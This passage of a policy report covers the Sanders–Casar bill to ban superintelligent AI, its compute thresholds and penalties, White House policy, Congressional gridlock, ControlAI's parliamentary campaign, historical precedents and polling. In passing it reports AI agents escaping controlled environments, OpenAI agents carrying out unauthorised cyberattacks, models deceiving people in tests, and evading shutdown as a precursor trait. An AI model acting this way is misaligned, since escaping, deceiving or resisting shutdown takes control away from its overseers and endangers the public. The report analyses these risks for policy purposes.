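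The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. According to LegisLetter, by June 2026 it had cosponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee, but the full Senate had not debated it.

### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, first approached AI as a question of jobs and wealth. In a December 2025 interview, reported in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, he asked how people without work would feed their families. In February 2026 he told the Senate that AI and robotics were the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). The next month he introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), under which the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide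 AI Data Center Freeze* reported that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted those laws to deal with electricity bills, lost jobs and union labour as well as safety.

By September, after the Hugging Face breach, loss of control had become Bernie Sanders's main argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cited the companies' earlier pledges to pause.

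Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress that month. A briefing is less useful than a hearing for holding anyone to what they said, because members do not have to take a position and Congress does not normally publish a transcript. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

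### What the ban bill contains

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Its main provisions would permanently ban some systems and pause many others.

The ban covers AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This wording comes from Sanders's press release, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

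The sponsors had narrowed the first test since their announcement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that current models already matched people across a broad range of tasks. It is harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains, though this too depends on how a court would count domains.

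The proposed ban would also cover precursors to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some characteristics that would make a system a precursor, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading a shutdown order, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

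The pause would apply to any *advanced AI system*, which the House bill generally defines as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet on the market. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

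The department would have a seat in the president's cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. Developers would submit their plans to it before starting work and need its approval before releasing a model. It could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable. It would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year.

Company decision-makers and people outside any company could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its permission to operate and forfeit its assets, and HK01 reports that the government could dissolve it. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

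The provision on other countries would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, by working with allies and using export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared the effort to Cold War agreements. The domestic pause would begin even if no other country agreed to one.

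#### The problem with the end of the pause

The president nominates the head of a department, and the Senate has to confirm the choice. The pause could not end until the department was fully staffed, so a president who left posts empty would prolong it. A president who disliked AI regulation could end it by quickly filling the department with people who would write weak rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend on the politics of appointments as well as on progress in safety research.

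### Which systems would it cover?

When Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B, each H100 chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 would take a month, and 100,000 would take three days. Universities would rarely have enough chips to reach that total, but a large technology company could do it in less than a week. The strictest limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that total.

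| System | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model that needs 10²⁷ operations | Nobody may train it | Legal with approval, unless it is superintelligent or a precursor |
| A finished model above 10²⁵ that is not yet on the market | Nobody may deploy it | Legal with approval, on the same condition |
| A chatbot above 10²⁵ that people already use | People may go on using it, but its developer may not retrain it | Subject to the new department's rules |
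| A language model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Legal, unless it is a precursor | The same |
| A small biology model that could help to design a weapon | Probably illegal as a precursor | The same |

The ban on modification in the third row could make AI less safe. A company that found its chatbot giving dangerous advice would normally retrain it, but the ban would forbid this unless the law made an exception for repairs. The ban could also affect people who modify open-weight models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A student who fine-tuned a copy on a few rented chips would be modifying a covered system, and the bill's criminal penalties are not limited to people who work for companies.

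The rule on precursors may matter more than the threshold, because laboratories have already seen several of the listed characteristics. Frontier models have deceived people in tests, and OpenAI's agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in July. Under a strict reading, many current models could be illegal. But according to the press release, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors want developers to repair such models where they can. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot.

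David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has objected to the 10²⁵-FLOPs threshold. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the leading models use about 100 times as much compute, so the rules would burden smaller developers and help the richest ones. He was responding to Amodei's proposals, but the objection also applies to the Sanders–Casar bill. Its sponsors could reply that training keeps getting more efficient, so in a few years a low threshold would cover models as capable as today's best.

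### Supporters and critics

Some current employees of AI companies back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both went further than the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, who asked only for the means to slow down.

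Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pressing Congress to act but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause at home before an international agreement. If China did not pause, it could use the time to catch up. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", and the larger that lead is, the less a short pause would risk. But the pause has no fixed end, so nobody can say how much of its lead the United States would lose. A version that expired unless Congress renewed it would answer part of the objection.

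The Senate sent its version to the commerce committee, and the House sent its own to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither bill had left committee by early December.

### Where members of Congress stand

| Members | Party and chamber | Danger they name | What they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Independent, Senate | Human extinction | A ban on superintelligence and a pause |
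| Greg Casar, Yassamin Ansari | Democrats, House | AI too powerful to control | The same |
| Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Republican and Democrat, Senate | Loss of control, attacks with AI | Compulsory federal tests |
| Angus King, Maggie Hassan | Independent and Democrat, Senate | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks | A safety review office, in the 2024 bill |
| Mike Rounds | Republican, Senate | Military effects of artificial general intelligence | A steering committee at the Pentagon |
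| Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler | Democrat and Republican, House | Rogue AI agents | Voluntary standards |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat, House | Risks of the race with China | Inspections and standards agreed with China |

Politicians in both parties worry about dangerous AI, but support for a ban comes from the left. Apart from Sanders, the sponsors named in news reports are all Democrats. Among Republicans, Hawley has gone furthest towards compulsory rules. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Gottheimer and Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines, which Common Dreams described as voluntary, for the safe use of agents.

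Some members of Congress have acknowledged the danger without sponsoring a bill on it. At a hearing on China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked witnesses whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI system that the whole world would then have to contain. Her question is close to the argument for an international agreement, although the committee usually focuses on how to beat China.

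Rounds proposed a committee of officials in *S. 2604* (2025), and Congress included a version of it in its annual defence act that December. The committee does not restrict any developer. Because Congress has to pass the defence act every year, a modest proposal like this can become law as part of it.

### The election and the speech of 2 December

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes, and they can order company executives to testify. They will still need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. Bills that have not passed by January lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

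Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wrote the day after the election that a pause, regulation and a ban should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Voters had not clearly asked the party for this. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 measures on data centres were on local ballots and some 33 restrictive ones passed, but that people were voting mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

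Sanders cited those votes in a Senate speech on 2 December and called AI a "national emergency". He said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had voted to stop or limit new data centres. That is a higher share than in Landes's count, though the two may cover different votes. He also cited a poll in which 81% of Americans said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. The poll is better evidence for his case than the local votes, but respondents may want more regulation because of deepfakes or lost jobs.

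Sanders focused on the loss of human control over AI. If AI becomes smarter than people, he said, "there is a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and threaten humanity's existence, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He compared AI companies to a restaurant that a health department would shut for making its customers ill. He told senators to listen to experts rather than take his word for it, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* reports that he also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

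He made a weaker argument when he suggested that recent failures in banking, email and air travel might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". Such failures are little evidence that people are losing control of AI unless investigators trace them to it.

Burnham had warned British MPs of similar dangers two days earlier, and Sanders repeated his figures on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Burnham can introduce a government bill but has chosen to wait for other countries. Sanders lacks the votes to pass the bill he has written, but plans to reintroduce it in January.

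### The administration's case

Trump sees AI as a race that the United States must win. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September. On this view, a rule that slows American companies makes it more likely that China will have the most powerful military and economic technology. China has not offered to limit its training, and inspectors could not yet verify such a limit. A government more worried about China than about AI itself would have good reason to refuse a one-sided pause.

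The administration has practical objections too. A licensing office may not understand models that change every few months, and a slow decision could keep useful products from patients and businesses. As Sacks argued, large companies can pay for compliance more easily than small competitors. Officials can instead learn about dangerous models through cooperation and deal with particular threats as they appear.

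Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licences before release, The Standard reports, but it includes measures against national security risks. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release. He later announced an AI Force and an AI "czar" to lead federal policy, and in October he gave the czar job to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence.

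Trump's statements have been more dismissive than his orders. In mid-September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That would leave the country's protection to the judgement of whoever holds the office. It also wouldn't help if the president learned of a failure inside a company too late, as OpenAI's own managers did in July.

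#### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

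The accord still has some value. It applies to nearly all the leading American developers at once, so complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. An auditor might have asked OpenAI how well it had confined its agents. Companies that have already hired auditors and formed committees would also spend less to comply with a later law.

The accord's weakness is that the companies pay for the checks and can ignore the results. An auditor who found a model too dangerous could tell the board, and perhaps the White House, but could not stop its release. The accord also does not limit the pace of development or the size of training runs, and it leaves out developers who did not sign. It most resembles the promises companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, but adds an outside auditor.

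### Why has concern in both parties not become law?

The most persistent obstacle has been a dispute over *pre-emption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Technology companies and many Republicans prefer one national standard to 50 different ones. Most Democrats, and some Republicans, want to keep state laws until Congress agrees on something at least as strong.

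In 2025 House Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican behind the plan, promised that federal guardrails would follow, while Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, opposed it, according to CBN News. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) describes how Republican leaders tried in November to add pre-emption to the defence act. That attempt also failed. A separate House bill to suspend some state laws, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), went to a dozen committees and did not advance. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

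These fights took up much of the time Congress gave to AI and changed how each side saw a federal safety law. Supporters of strong rules had to ask whether a national law would remove existing state protections. Industry had less reason to accept a national law that left those protections in place.

Committee chairs had a similar effect with less publicity. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on compulsory tests, Sanders's data centre bill and his proposed ban on superintelligence all went to the Senate commerce committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was among the main supporters of pre-emption. A chairman can let a bill die by never calling a vote, and Hawley and Blumenthal could not force Cruz to call one. The election removes this obstacle in January, when Cruz's party will lose the chair.

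Members of Congress who agree about the danger also disagree about what to do. Someone who wants voluntary standards for agents may see Sanders's bill as a threat to the whole industry, and Sanders would probably consider such standards an excuse for not acting. General bills make agreement harder. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines AI to include any artificial system that learns from experience and improves with data. A law that broad would affect banks, hospitals and carmakers, each with its own reasons to object.

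The companies' public warnings have not led them to support strong bills. Politico obtained a draft federal law from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds are a reasonable definition of catastrophe, but regulators would find it hard to prove in advance that a particular model will cause one. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage, so an official could not have used it to show that the agents had met the threshold.

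Sanders blames the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that the industry spends on lobbying and campaigns. Investors and executives, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The money makes it safer for members of Congress to oppose regulation, but it does not explain why Hawley and Blumenthal failed to attract more cosponsors before most of it was spent.

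Congress has acted on AI where the harm was easier to see. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. Both chambers passed it almost unanimously. Victims could describe what had happened to them, and the law required little of AI developers. A law to prevent loss of control would have to impose restrictions before anyone is hurt, and most of the burden would fall on companies that the president considers essential to beating China.

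## Does open acknowledgement by politicians lead to action?

Few of the politicians who have warned about superintelligence have the power to restrict it. ControlAI and similar groups believe such warnings still make a law more likely, and past cases partly support this view. Warnings from leaders have led to new research institutes and negotiations within a few years, but binding rules came quickly only when somebody had already done the preparatory work and people in power were ready to complete it.

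### How a statement is meant to bring about a law

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, sets out the plan. Lawmakers and the public first learn of the danger, informed governments then ban superintelligence at home, and a coalition of countries enforces a wider ban. A politician's public statement could help in five ways:

- Colleagues with the same private worry find it safer to speak.
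- The subject gets onto the agenda of the legislature or the cabinet.
- Ministers assign officials and money to it.
- Voters and journalists can hold the speaker to what he or she said.
- Other governments learn that this one takes the danger seriously.

Any of these can fail while the others work.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behaviour can depend on one member's willingness to act. In a group of 100 MPs who all privately fear superintelligence, one might speak out whatever the others do, another once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 would end up speaking out. But if the MP who needed one colleague to go first needed two instead, the boldest MP would speak out and nobody would follow, even though the other 99 MPs were just as willing as before. A few extra signatures could therefore set off many more or have no effect.

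People also act on what they think others believe. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley found in 2019 that Americans and Chinese, including political elites, underestimated how many others shared their concern about climate change. People who learned the true figures became more willing to support climate policies. Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), calls what is missing *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. ControlAI has adopted the idea, and García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives common knowledge as the aim of the briefings she held as a policy adviser. A published list of names can create it, but private briefings alone cannot, because an MP who leaves one does not know what colleagues have heard.

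John Kingdon interviewed officials in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that an opportunity to act on a subject arises when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable, and that the opportunity soon passes. This is a good reason for ControlAI to have drafted a bill before it had an MP to introduce it. It also matters which part of government takes up the subject. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post argued that the British letter in favour of a ban was moving AI from technology policy into national security, where ministers accept higher economic costs and trust voluntary promises less.

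Politicians can also change what their own supporters think. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often adopt the policy views of politicians they already like, rather than choosing politicians for their policies. A warning from Burnham or Sanders might therefore create some of the public demand a law needs, though perhaps only among people who already like them.

Holding politicians to their promises often works. In a 2017 study of more than 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries, Robert Thomson and colleagues found that parties governing alone kept most of theirs. Labour has not yet kept its pledge to regulate the most powerful AI models, although LabourList and others have repeatedly reminded ministers of it. A backbencher's signature is a weaker commitment than a manifesto pledge, because nobody can blame a backbencher for failing to pass a law.

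Governments have reason to discount one another's words, since statements are easy to make. But Michael Tomz found in survey experiments in 2007 that Americans thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. If leaders lose support at home for breaking their word, their public commitments carry some weight abroad, though Beijing would learn very little from a speech about extinction by a member of the House of Lords. Credible commitments could matter a great deal between two states racing to build advanced AI, each of which might hold back if it knew how frightened the other was.

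### ControlAI's campaign as a test

The most detailed assessment of the British campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time. The post describes a funnel that begins with ControlAI's first approach to a politician. Its figures cover December 2024 to 5 May 2026.

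| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cold approach | ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament |
| Briefing | More than 160 meetings |
| Signature | 125 politicians, 93 of them at Westminster |
| Public statement on extinction risk | 20 |
| Parliamentary action | Two Lords debates and the NC12 amendment, with 12 MPs behind it |

About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff did this work. The total is five higher than on ControlAI's own list that month. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% later signed.

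That is a high rate, but it applies only to people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more interested than those who did not. The meetings also cannot account for all the signatures. If 160 different people who were not yet supporters had each attended one meeting, about 78 would have signed. The other 47 or so signatures must have come another way, such as by email. The evaluators credit 5 to 10 signatures to messages from members of the public, who sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website.

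#### Was it unusually fast?

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety. They looked at the number of supporters, the time and staff needed, how much each campaign asked of politicians, and advantages such as famous backers or founders with political contacts. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and was the only one that started with none of those advantages.

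The table below has a separate row for Westminster because two of the three comparison campaigns counted only MPs and the third counted MPs and peers. The yearly rates are calculated from the evaluators' figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | About 3 | 23 |
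| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

On these figures ControlAI did well, but it was not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour. It also recruited MPs, who can pass or defeat a government's bills, less than half as quickly as the People's Pledge did. But superintelligence was a much stranger subject in 2024 than Europe was in 2011, when most voters already wanted a referendum.

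The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft. The evaluators declare this conflict of interest, and they end their post by recommending more funding for the campaign. They concede that getting signatures is not the same as changing policy, and that they cannot separate the effect of ControlAI's method from the effect of its skill in applying it.

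Commenters on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a post defending ControlAI's approach, questioned the value of politicians' signatures. One counted 35 MPs on the list at the time and noted that 33 had signed a recent motion about chatbots. He looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

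ControlAI's side replied that experts had said politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and that the signatures proved them wrong. ControlAI aims for a sequence of public actions, each harder than the last. The best evidence that some politicians move on to stronger demands is the letter of September 2026, in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban. But there is no sign of the cascade Granovetter described. City AM reported more than 100 signers in December 2025, after about a year, so the campaign had been gaining at least eight a month. Over the next five months it gained fewer than five a month. The people easiest to convince may already have signed, and staff were by then also working on debates and an amendment.

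### What would have happened without the campaign?

MPs had heard the warning long before ControlAI began its briefings. In January 2023 an Oxford researcher told a Commons committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*. Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit followed that autumn, but none of this led a large group of MPs to ask for a law on extinction risk. This suggests that information alone was not enough and that somebody had to ask politicians for something specific.

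The evaluators argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause, because no legislators outside Britain had spoken out so strongly. That is weak evidence, since Britain also had the summit and AISI and was the most likely place for legislators to speak out anyway. American politicians have since gone at least as far. When the evaluators wrote, ControlAI had little more than one full-time worker in the United States and had briefed 18 members of Congress.

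News events, as well as campaigners, helped prompt politicians to raise the subject in September 2026. Sir Ed Davey put his question to Burnham after a newspaper report about Anthropic. After two Anthropic researchers gave public warnings, Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence, LBC reported.

ControlAI's influence is easier to see in what worried politicians asked for. Without the texts it drafted, they would probably have given fewer and more general speeches. Canada offers some evidence that the method works elsewhere. A single employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and more than 30 MPs and senators then backed a call for an international ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Hinton and Bengio also live in Canada,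 which may have made its politicians more receptive.

ControlAI could test whether its briefings change what MPs say by choosing at random which MPs to brief first, then comparing what the two groups said in the following months. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran a similar experiment in 2008. They randomly chose half the members of New Mexico's House of Representatives and sent them poll results from their own districts on a spending bill. Those members then voted more in line with local opinion than the others did.

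### Thatcher's climate speeches

Margaret Thatcher was among the first heads of government to warn about climate change. On 27 September 1988 she told the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". No television crews came. On 8 November 1989 she asked the UN General Assembly for a convention on climate change by 1992, with binding protocols to follow.

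Research was the first action to follow Thatcher's warnings about climate change. In May 1990 she opened the Hadley Centre, which is still one of the world's most important climate research institutes. Governments signed the climate convention in June 1992, on the schedule she had proposed, but she had lost office by then and it set no binding limits on emissions. Britain did not pass a law to limit its own emissions until 2008, twenty years after her first speech on climate change.

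Much of this might have happened without Thatcher. The NASA scientist James Hansen had told American senators in June 1988 that global warming had begun, and UN agencies were already setting up their climate panel. The Green Party won about 15% of the British vote in the European election of June 1989, which gave her a political reason to return to the subject. British emissions fell in the 1990s mainly because power companies switched from coal to gas after privatisation. In a 2002 book, Thatcher attacked climate campaigners as alarmist, so even a prime minister's acknowledgement may not last.

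Her speeches probably made the research happen sooner and gave the negotiations a prominent supporter. Sunak's warning about AI similarly led to an institute within weeks but no law.

### The climate emergency of 2019

On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons approved, without a vote, a motion from the Labour opposition declaring an environment and climate emergency. The motion was not binding, but eight weeks later Britain had a legal duty to reduce its net emissions to zero by 2050, replacing the earlier target of a cut of at least 80%.

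This speed owed more to other causes than to the declaration. In October 2018, ministers had asked their statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to review the target, and the committee recommended net zero the day after the Commons motion. The Climate Change Act of 2008 already allowed ministers to tighten the target by order, so Parliament did not need to pass a new act. Extinction Rebellion had blocked roads in London in April, and Theresa May, who was about to leave office, wanted a legacy. At most, the declaration made it harder to oppose a change that was already coming.

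The campaign for the 2008 Act is a closer precedent for ControlAI. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005. According to lgonza, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion. Eighteen months after the launch, the government promised a bill, and the Act became law two years later. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, also supported a bill, so the main parties were competing to look greener. By May 2026 ControlAI had been campaigning for almost as long, but it had neither a mass membership nor a party leader who wanted to promise more than the government.

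Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019. The next day, the Canadian government approved the expansion of a large oil pipeline. Canada had no equivalent of the British Act at the time, and the declaration gave nobody the power to stop the project. Britain has no such law for AI, so if MPs declared an AI emergency, the government would have no legal limit to tighten.

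### Reagan and Gorbachev

On 21 November 1985, at the end of their first meeting, in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's compliance. START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, followed in 1991.

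This looks like the strongest case for acknowledgement as a signal between rivals, because each leader could now assume that the other did not believe in a winnable war, and could tell his own generals so. But Reagan had used the same words in 1982 and 1984, when relations were terrible, and no agreement followed. The main changes were on the Soviet side. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. American and Soviet negotiators resumed talks that month, with years of earlier proposals to work from. NATO's new missiles in Europe also gave Moscow something to bargain for. The treaty became possible in 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting on a simultaneous deal about American missile defences.

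The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in a joint statement on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. It made nuclear threats during the war, and in 2023 it suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The same words had come before a breakthrough in the 1980s, so they cannot have been enough by themselves. In 1985 they helped two leaders who already wanted an agreement. Trump and Xi have not put into writing even their reported understanding on AI in military decisions.

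### What do voters think?

A politician who warns about AI is unlikely to shock the public, but how many people fear extinction depends heavily on the question. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) let people name the threats themselves, while YouGov asked Britons how concerned they were. The American polls reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* offered different scales of risk. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) also reported what people thought of AI's limits.

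| Poll | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | The three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, with no list to choose from | 9% named AI |
| YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | How concerned they are that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 29% very, 45% somewhat |
| Public First, US, September 2026, in The Blaze | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
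| Ipsos, US, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% yes |
| YouGov, US, October 2025, in Android Central | How likely it is that AI "will never surpass human intelligence" | 61% somewhat or very likely |

Three-quarters of Britons say they are concerned, but fewer than one in ten think of AI unprompted, so campaigners and sceptics can both cite accurate figures. The open question is a better guide to what is on people's minds, and the YouGov question to what they will accept when somebody raises the subject. Many people cannot have firm views yet. A headline that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity is hard to reconcile with the 61% who thought it would probably never become more intelligent than people.

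Support for slower development is more consistent. In an Opinium poll of British adults in September 2026, 37% wanted development of the most powerful AI systems paused until there are stronger safeguards and 18% wanted it stopped altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. That month, Public First asked people in Britain, the United States and four other countries whether AI is advanced enough and further work should pause, or whether developers should carry on for the sake of the benefits. Between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to carry on, InfoCom reported.

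Ipsos also asked Americans to choose between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of the rest of the world. 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead was, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But in the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported that most Americans thought their country had to develop AI faster than China, and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Politicians could cite the two polls in support of opposite policies.

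All these September polls were taken during a burst of warnings from people inside AI companies, and Opinium's Priya Minhas credited those warnings with changing attitudes. If she is right, the public has taken its cues more from engineers than from politicians. The effect may fade. Anthony Downs suggested in 1972 that public alarm usually fades once people realise how much a solution would cost.

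People may also worry about AI without making it a priority. When ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office, asked adults in June about the important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living and 78% the National Health Service. In America, few people think either party is better at handling AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. An MP who signs a statement and then does nothing is therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it, so public accountability is currently the weakest part of the advocates' argument.

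### Could acknowledgement do harm?

A statement can replace action. It lets a politician look responsible while giving up almost nothing, and a government that has just announced principles and a committee can ask critics to wait for the results. The Canadian pipeline is a clear example, and Burnham's warning could become another if no bill follows. Supporters of such statements reply that saying nothing would not have produced a law either, and that a prime minister who has said AI may escape human control will find it harder to vote down a bill on the subject. Both arguments can be true. In practice, the difference is whether the politician is next asked for something more demanding, with a deadline.

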